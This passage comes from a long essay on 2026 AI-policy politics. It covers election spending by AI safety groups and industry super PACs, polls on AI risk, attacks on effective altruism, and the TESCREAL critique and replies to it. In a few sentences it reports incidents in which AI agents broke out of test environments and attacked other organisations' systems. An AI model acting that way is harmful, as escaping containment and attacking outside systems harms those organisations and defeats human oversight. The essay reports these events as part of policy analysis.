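| Guardrails Alliance, one of the safety groups | $11.7 million raised | Included above |
| Leading the Future and affiliates | More than $100 million at launch | $28.4 million |
| Innovation Council Action | $100 million promised | No record of any |

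By these figures, the safety side outspent its best-known opponent by about 70%, which does not fit the picture of a few underfunded researchers facing a rich industry. The comparison is uneven, though, because the first row totals spending by a whole side, including individual donors, while the industry's rows leave out the super PACs that Meta set up for state elections.

Money spent outside elections matters too. Politico listed $97 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. The grants to RAND, the Center for AI Safety and the first Horizon fellows bring the total to about $121 million, roughly what Leading the Future had at its launch. But the grants covered several years, and much of the money paid for research on other subjects. No comparable total exists for what the companies spend on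 lobbyists, think tanks and advertising.

Disclosure is incomplete on both sides. Super PACs name their donors, but the politically active nonprofits that often accompany them do not have to. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, has both a super PAC and a nonprofit, and its $11.7 million is their combined total. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, but money that reaches Horizon through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation is much harder to trace.

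Innovation Council Action has disclosed the least. Sacks endorsed it when it launched in March 2026, and it promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, reports that the money never appeared and that the group's super PAC closed without raising or spending anything. A company filing in Utah shows that two of its three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. Craft replied that it was not a donor or involved, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

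This reply closely resembles Open Philanthropy's about Horizon. In both cases the official link is weaker than critics suggest, but the personal links are strong. Horizon has at least confirmed who first funded it. If its fellows should disclose who pays them, so should an organisation that has two of Sacks's colleagues on its board and campaigns for the policies he recommends to the president.

### Whether money bought results

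Leading the Future's record suggests that money alone had limited power over AI policy in 2026. It spent $8.2 million, more than a quarter of its total, against Alex Bores, a New York politician running for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

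It received no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected. A spokesman for Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin blame the AI incidents of 2026 and an electorate that wanted regulation.

The industry's fundraising also prompted donations to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a "ruthless political entity" to frighten politicians into silence. Eliosoff gave to both parties, but Trump's allies could still portray him unfavorably as an effective altruist spending a crypto fortune on elections.

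### The effect on the public

Forlini suggests that the attacks on effective altruism backfired, because anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since they began. The evidence is a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was already reporting the poll on 16 September, two days after Trump's "hoax" remark. Most respondents had probably not heard the attacks when they answered. The 63% probably reflects opinion just before the campaign, after a week of alarming news.

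Later polls show that concern remained high.

| Poll | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 16 September | 63% see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September | 73% are concerned about a future threat to human survival |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September | 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies |
| AP-NORC | 8 October | 64% think AI is developing too fast |

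The rise from 63% to 73% does not show that worry increased, because it is easier to be "concerned" about a threat than to rate its risk as moderate or higher. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the AP-NORC poll found that eight in ten wanted humans to stay in control of AI and people had little confidence in either party to manage it.

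The campaign therefore did not cause concern about AI to collapse, but it may have made concern lower than it would otherwise have been, particularly among Republicans. Testing this would have required polls that asked the same question before and after 14 September, so that the change among Republicans could be compared with the change among Democrats. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

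The campaign probably had only a small effect on public fear of AI, because in early 2025 no more than 2% of Americans could show that they knew what effective altruism was. When an official blamed the movement for fears about AI, most listeners had never heard of it. People who learned of it from Fox News may now dislike it but be no less afraid of AI.

In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), Peter Singer, the philosopher who helped to inspire the movement, replied that most people who know its principles support it, citing *The Economist*. That was also true before the attacks, and people who know a movement's principles well tend to be sympathetic to it. The movement's leaders seem to have found the attention useful. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Robinson said "We're on an up right now" and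 pointed to attendance at a conference in New York in October.

### The effect on officials

The people who wrote the memo and the slogan probably cared more about Republican officials than about the average voter. One episode is direct evidence that the messenger mattered to those officials. Months before the September attacks, some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president, a senior official told Curi and Caputo. Amodei lost a chance to make his case in person for a reason unrelated to whether he was right. But the remark was about Amodei himself, and it came from one unnamed official during a wider quarrel between the company and the administration.

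Anthropic acts as if being associated with effective altruism harms it. Its president told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles for its models, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". People may go to some trouble to avoid such an association even if it does them little harm.

Trump moved some way towards the warnings while his allies attacked the people giving them. In early October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned Emil Michael, who had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian a month earlier, to set up incident reporting. In early November, Reuters reported Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did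 not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

The tone probably changed more because of the polls and the incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems than because of anyone's reputation. The change also shows that officials can reject a movement while adopting part of its agenda. Attacking effective altruism may even have helped an administration that wanted to act on AI without seeming to give in to Anthropic.

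Congress had passed none of the three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI by early December, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Democrats wrote two of them, and the third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, had a single Republican backer. One would expect this lack of Republican support if the campaign had made Republicans afraid of being linked with "doomers". One would also expect it without the campaign, since the bills were new, an election had just taken place, and the 2023 licensing proposal had failed when hardly anyone in Washington was attacking effective altruism by name. Leading the Future noted that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate. If the attacks did any lasting damage, it would be among the Republicans needed to reach that number, and no one has surveyed them.

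## The charge that AI safety is an ideological movement

The officials who attacked effective altruism in 2026 accused it of holding American AI back. Since 2023, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres had been making nearly the opposite charge, that effective altruism and six related ideologies started the race to build advanced AI. Gebru, a computer scientist, worked on AI ethics at Google and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres, a philosopher, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had spent ten years in the movement and worked largely on AI safety. Torres therefore knows the people involved, but readers can suspect a grievance, as with staff who leave an AI company. "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the online journal *First Monday* in 2024, sets out Gebru and Torres's case in full.

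### From eugenics to artificial general intelligence

Gebru and Torres ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains what oil companies do, but at most half of what AI companies do. Investors such as Microsoft expect a return, but Torres thinks the founders acted on beliefs about the future that they held before they had anything to sell.

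In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) writes that they used three kinds of evidence: writings by leading figures, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and historical work on eugenics and transhumanism. These sources can show what prominent people wrote and who paid whom, but not how many AI researchers share the beliefs.

The acronym stands for seven ideologies. The table follows Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper.

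| Ideology | Main idea | Began | Associated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman" | 1957 | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, helped by free markets | 1988 | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform human history | 1991 | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
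| Cosmism | AIs and posthumans should spread through space and remake the universe | 2010 | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | 2009 | Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good | 2011 | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority | Late 2010s | MacAskill, Bostrom |

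Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics through transhumanism. The British scientist Francis Galton argued in 1869 that people inherit ability, and coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 until 1979. The biologist Julian Huxley named transhumanism in a 1957 essay on how the human species could transcend itself, and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

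Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to "improve" people within a single generation. Supporters of the second wave say they reject the first wave's prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt this and present the TESCREAL bundle as an example.

Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as a bundle. The ideologies share roots and many members. Their followers, like those of some religions, expect either paradise or apocalypse, and AGI could bring either. Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes throughout, including support for the work of Charles Murray, a writer on race and IQ. Globaia repeats one of their examples, a former effective altruist's account of an internal scoring system that would have deducted points for an IQ of 100. Finally, Gebru and Torres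 say the ideologies have rich and powerful supporters, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Dustin Moskovitz and the investor Marc Andreessen.

The movement has ties to AGI companies through their founders and early funding. Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a 2007 book and co-founded DeepMind three years later. DeepMind's founders won Thiel's backing after meeting him around the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of superhuman AI. Torres says that Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the first $704 million that Anthropic raised. On this account, some of the people who now warn about AGI helped start the race to build it. Gebru and Torres add that the warnings still help the companies, which can present themselves as protecting humanity while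 selling unsafe products.

The paper recommends building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, but nobody can list all the jobs of a system that is meant to do everything. The paper's example is Galactica, a Meta model advertised as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. This recommendation depends least on the paper's history, since an engineer could accept it without knowing or caring about Galton.

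### What the label hides

The TESCREAL bundle contains people who want opposite things. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* points out that Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that delaying AI causes deaths that AI could have prevented.

Brennan grants that the two share some unusual assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligent beings should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on little, though a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in voting and in the right to criticise rulers. The label is useful to outsiders in the same way. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become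 posthuman.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres describes a range of positions within one community, from "doomers" to "accelerationists", with the Future of Life Institute's proposal for a six-month pause in between. Torres told Hendrix that even the most extreme doomers want AGI eventually, because they expect it to bring immortality and space travel, and only think people are not ready for it. The paper also acknowledges that many employees of AI companies reject these ideas or have never noticed how close they are to them.

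This answer is reasonable for a historian of ideas, but it does not help a legislator, who hears from opposing sides that companies must stop and that they must hurry. It also weakens the paper's explanation of the race. If the same worldview leads some people to build AGI quickly and others to campaign against building it, something else must determine which they do, and money and rivalry are obvious candidates.

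Brennan also argues that longtermist philosophy matters less than Torres thinks. Torres objects most strongly to its claim that the deaths of everyone alive would be a smaller loss than the loss of trillions of future people who would never exist. Bostrom has estimated that the universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives, more than 100 million times the number of people alive today. Someone who took this arithmetic literally could use it to justify almost any atrocity.

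But the case for worrying about AI does not depend on those numbers, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion living people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to act. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect very powerful systems long before 2100, and that philosophers in the movement treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. If Brennan is right, Torres and the longtermists mostly disagree about the facts, and whether someone puts AI or climate change first depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years.

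Brennan mostly answers essays that Torres wrote alone, some of which go much further than the paper with Gebru. In one, Torres called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan replies that this would harm many living people, including those who depend on ventilators. This is a good reply to that essay, but Brennan hardly mentions eugenics and so leaves the paper's historical argument largely unanswered.

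### How well the history holds up

Gebru and Torres's strongest evidence is that a few people connect most of the seven ideologies. Huxley led a eugenics society. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and his later work became a foundation of longtermism. Yudkowsky was involved with the Extropians, then founded the Singularity Institute and later LessWrong.

Transhumanism's connection to effective altruism is looser. The movement began with a focus on global poverty, inspired partly by Peter Singer's writing on the duty to help poor and distant people. Its leaders took up the far future later, so transhumanism influenced part of the movement but was not its origin.

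Torres also told Hendrix that AGI would almost certainly not be discussed today if these ideologies had never existed. But Globaia's own timeline includes the 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field. The workshop's organisers already wanted machines capable of the most advanced human thought, two years before Huxley's essay. A defender of Torres's claim could reply that most researchers gave up on this goal after early promises failed, and that enthusiasts from the bundle revived it. That is plausible for 2010, when DeepMind began, but less so after ChatGPT gave any large software company a commercial reason to pursue AGI.

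Tracing money can also make links look closer than they are. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under donations to xAI, Musk's AI company, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

### What the movement's members believe

Torres told Hendrix that white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley had created almost the whole vision of the future. The membership of effective altruism fits the "white men" part of that description fairly well and the "elite" part partly. Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in 2024 and received 2,078 responses. Of those who answered, 68.8% were men and 75% were white, and about 30% of those who named a university had attended one in the world's top 25. The survey also found that 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right and 7.3% were libertarian.

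The figures on political leanings count against the view that effective altruism is a right-wing project, but they do not refute the claim about eugenics, which also attracted people on the left. H. G. Wells, a socialist, was one of the utopian writers of first-wave eugenics.

Asking members what they believe is a better test. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that in the 2022 survey, 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. Only 27% agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds or other nonbiological beings, while 43% disagreed. Effective altruists are therefore divided about longtermism and mostly sceptical or undecided about the digital future that critics attribute to them.

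In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that the 2024 respondents would, on average, give 36.6% of the movement's resources to helping people now, 35.0% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to animals. Highly engaged members would give 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people now, so they fit the stereotype of a movement focused on longtermism somewhat better than less engaged members do.

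Belief in longtermism and in the value of digital minds is associated with giving AI risk a high priority, so ideology has some relevance. People who thought the movement should defer to mainstream experts gave AI a lower priority. This could mean that those most worried about AI are too sure of their own judgement, or that most mainstream experts had not yet said much about the danger when those people formed their views.

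Gebru and Torres say that founders, funders and prominent writers drive the race, and these are not the people who answer such a survey. A billionaire's beliefs can matter more than those of 2,000 members. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against the popular practice of applying the label to everyone in the movement than against the paper.

### Forums, prizes and grants

In the same issue of *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied technology policy in China and the United States, and colleagues made a case that depends less on the field's intellectual origins. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines what keeps the field together by looking at four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI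 progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* and discusses it on a forum. The student decides to work on reducing AI risk, gets a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers that forum members have posted. Nothing in this story is improper, but the student got a reading list, a purpose and perhaps a career from one group of people, and that group now has one more expert who agrees with it.

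Money also helps expand the community. Ahmed told Hendrix that the group began the study in 2022 because Bankman-Fried's fund was about to give a small, tightly knit community much more influence. Some of the fund's grants let computer science professors skip a semester's teaching to do research. Ahmed said some of these professors saw this as an ordinary grant and did not ask what ideological project lay behind it. Prizes can recruit outsiders in a similar way, since entrants work on questions the organisers have chosen.

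Ahmed also said that colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Researchers who take tobacco company money, by contrast, have to disclose it. Ahmed gave no count of such posts, but the account is consistent with many effective altruists having dropped the name after FTX collapsed. The complaint about undisclosed links is the critics' most useful point for an outsider, because disclosure would let readers judge how independent two warnings are of each other.

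The study by Ahmed and colleagues has no comparison group. It deliberately left out parallel communities such as AI ethics, and most academic fields also have online discussions, mentors and prizes. By Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count, ethics papers were less likely than safety papers even to mention the other field. Safety researchers may still be unusually cut off from academia as a whole. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes this point from a friendlier position, saying that the field built its own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths in doing so. Transformer's publisher has received Open Philanthropy grants, so hostility can't easily explain the criticism.

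The critics have their own small network. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative or too general, which the editors took as a sign of pressure not to discuss power. The reviewers' criticisms may also have been fair. Either way, Ahmed's paper and Gebru and Torres's are not fully independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence, as it would be for two safety researchers from the same club.

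The people Ahmed studied showed little interest in the paper, at least in public. Someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, and the post got three comments. The first complained that the text was hard to read and its main point hard to find, and the other two were about whose paper it was and how to format it.

### Whether the ancestry bears on the danger

Even if every link in the history is correct, the history is not evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control. Rejecting the danger because eugenicists influenced some of the people who describe it would be the genetic fallacy. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in AI systems, and his beliefs do not make their results wrong.

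The critics have a stronger case when they question what a warning means. Torres told Hendrix that longtermists count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity", so our species could disappear without "human extinction" taking place. They may also count it as an existential catastrophe if people survive but never reach the posthuman future. Globaia notes that leading figures have put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16–20% or more. An official who takes this as the chance that everyone dies would be misreading it. This ambiguity matters for estimates from longtermist philosophers, but much less for Hinton's warnings, which are about machines wiping out or replacing the people who exist now.

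Critics can also examine a warning's assumptions directly. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI, and recommends looking less at the worst possible outcome and more at how institutions and societies actually use AI. Defenders of a warning have to answer this kind of criticism with evidence, whoever wrote the warning.

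Some of the criticism is now out of date. Ahmed told Hendrix in 2024 that people who wanted to discuss "speculative risks" were taking up time that policymakers could have spent on problems with testable solutions. Two years later, AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, so at least part of what the safety researchers feared is now a practical problem. The incidents do not prove or disprove the larger claim about extinction. The harms that Gebru and Torres describe were already real, such as some Kenyan workers earning $1.32 an hour to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI's filters.

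### Bengio and the label

In May 2023 Bengio published an essay on how "rogue" AIs might arise. Gebru replied that he had "decided to FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle". As evidence she pointed to his prominent citation of Bostrom, and she posted an old email in which Bostrom had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom has apologised for the email, though People of Color in Tech said in *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) that he had not explicitly addressed its claim about IQ.

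Gebru had good reason to be angry that the field honoured Bostrom, who wrote the email. But a scientist who cites Bostrom on machine goals does not endorse his views on race, and Bengio gave technical reasons for his change of mind that had little to do with philosophy. Someone can also support a pause for the sake of people alive now, though the article in People of Color in Tech describes the pause letter that Bengio signed as rooted in longtermism, which it defines as the view that present lives and problems are unimportant compared with protecting humanity's future.

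There is no sign that the label reduced Bengio's influence with governments. Later in 2023 he signed the extinction statement, testified to the Senate and was appointed to chair the international report on AI safety. The label may have hurt his standing among AI ethics researchers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some of them think the influence of these ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of research on aligning AI with human intentions.

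### Who gained an audience

The critique has drawn attention. Brennan mentions endorsements of it in *Scientific American* and the *Financial Times*. The Logic's *Doom Inc*, an investigation of AI risk groups and their shared donors, introduces TESCREAL as a "more pejorative" name for people who call themselves longtermists or effective altruists. Andreessen added "TESCREAList" to his Twitter profile, so the label did not embarrass all of its targets. According to Wikipedia, *MIT Technology Review* reported that an audience laughed when Gebru presented the acronym in 2023, though they may have been laughing with her rather than at her.

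It has also brought its authors invitations. Truthdig hosted them at a public event in 2023, and the research institute Data & Society invited them in 2025 to discuss eugenics in the technology industry with Anita Say Chan, who had written a book on the subject.

*Whose Safety?* argues that AI safety researchers do not consider racism or discrimination catastrophic enough to address, and cites the paper to explain why. It also argues that the same priorities shaped the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Readers can check the second claim against the frameworks without deciding whether the first is fair. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that openly confrontational papers remain rare.

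Examples of people who lost an audience are much harder to find. No published study appears to have tested whether the people Gebru and Torres named received fewer citations, invitations or grants afterwards. Safety's share of papers at leading conferences kept rising quickly after the label had spread, according to the count in *Whose Safety?* itself. The share might have risen faster without the critique, but a large deterrent effect is unlikely.

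The critics have had less success in setting the agenda in Washington. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer once asked each participant at a forum on AI for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. That question came from the AI risk movement, although officials may well have invited critics of the movement too, since Hendrix believed that Janet Haven of Data & Society was there.

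Torres and Nate Soares both signed the November 2026 statement on Anthropic. Soares runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, which Gebru and Torres count among the bundle's main organisations. The statement's charge of "safety branding" closely resembles Gebru and Torres's complaint that AI companies hide behind the language of safety, and Torres was evidently willing to make the charge alongside a doomer.
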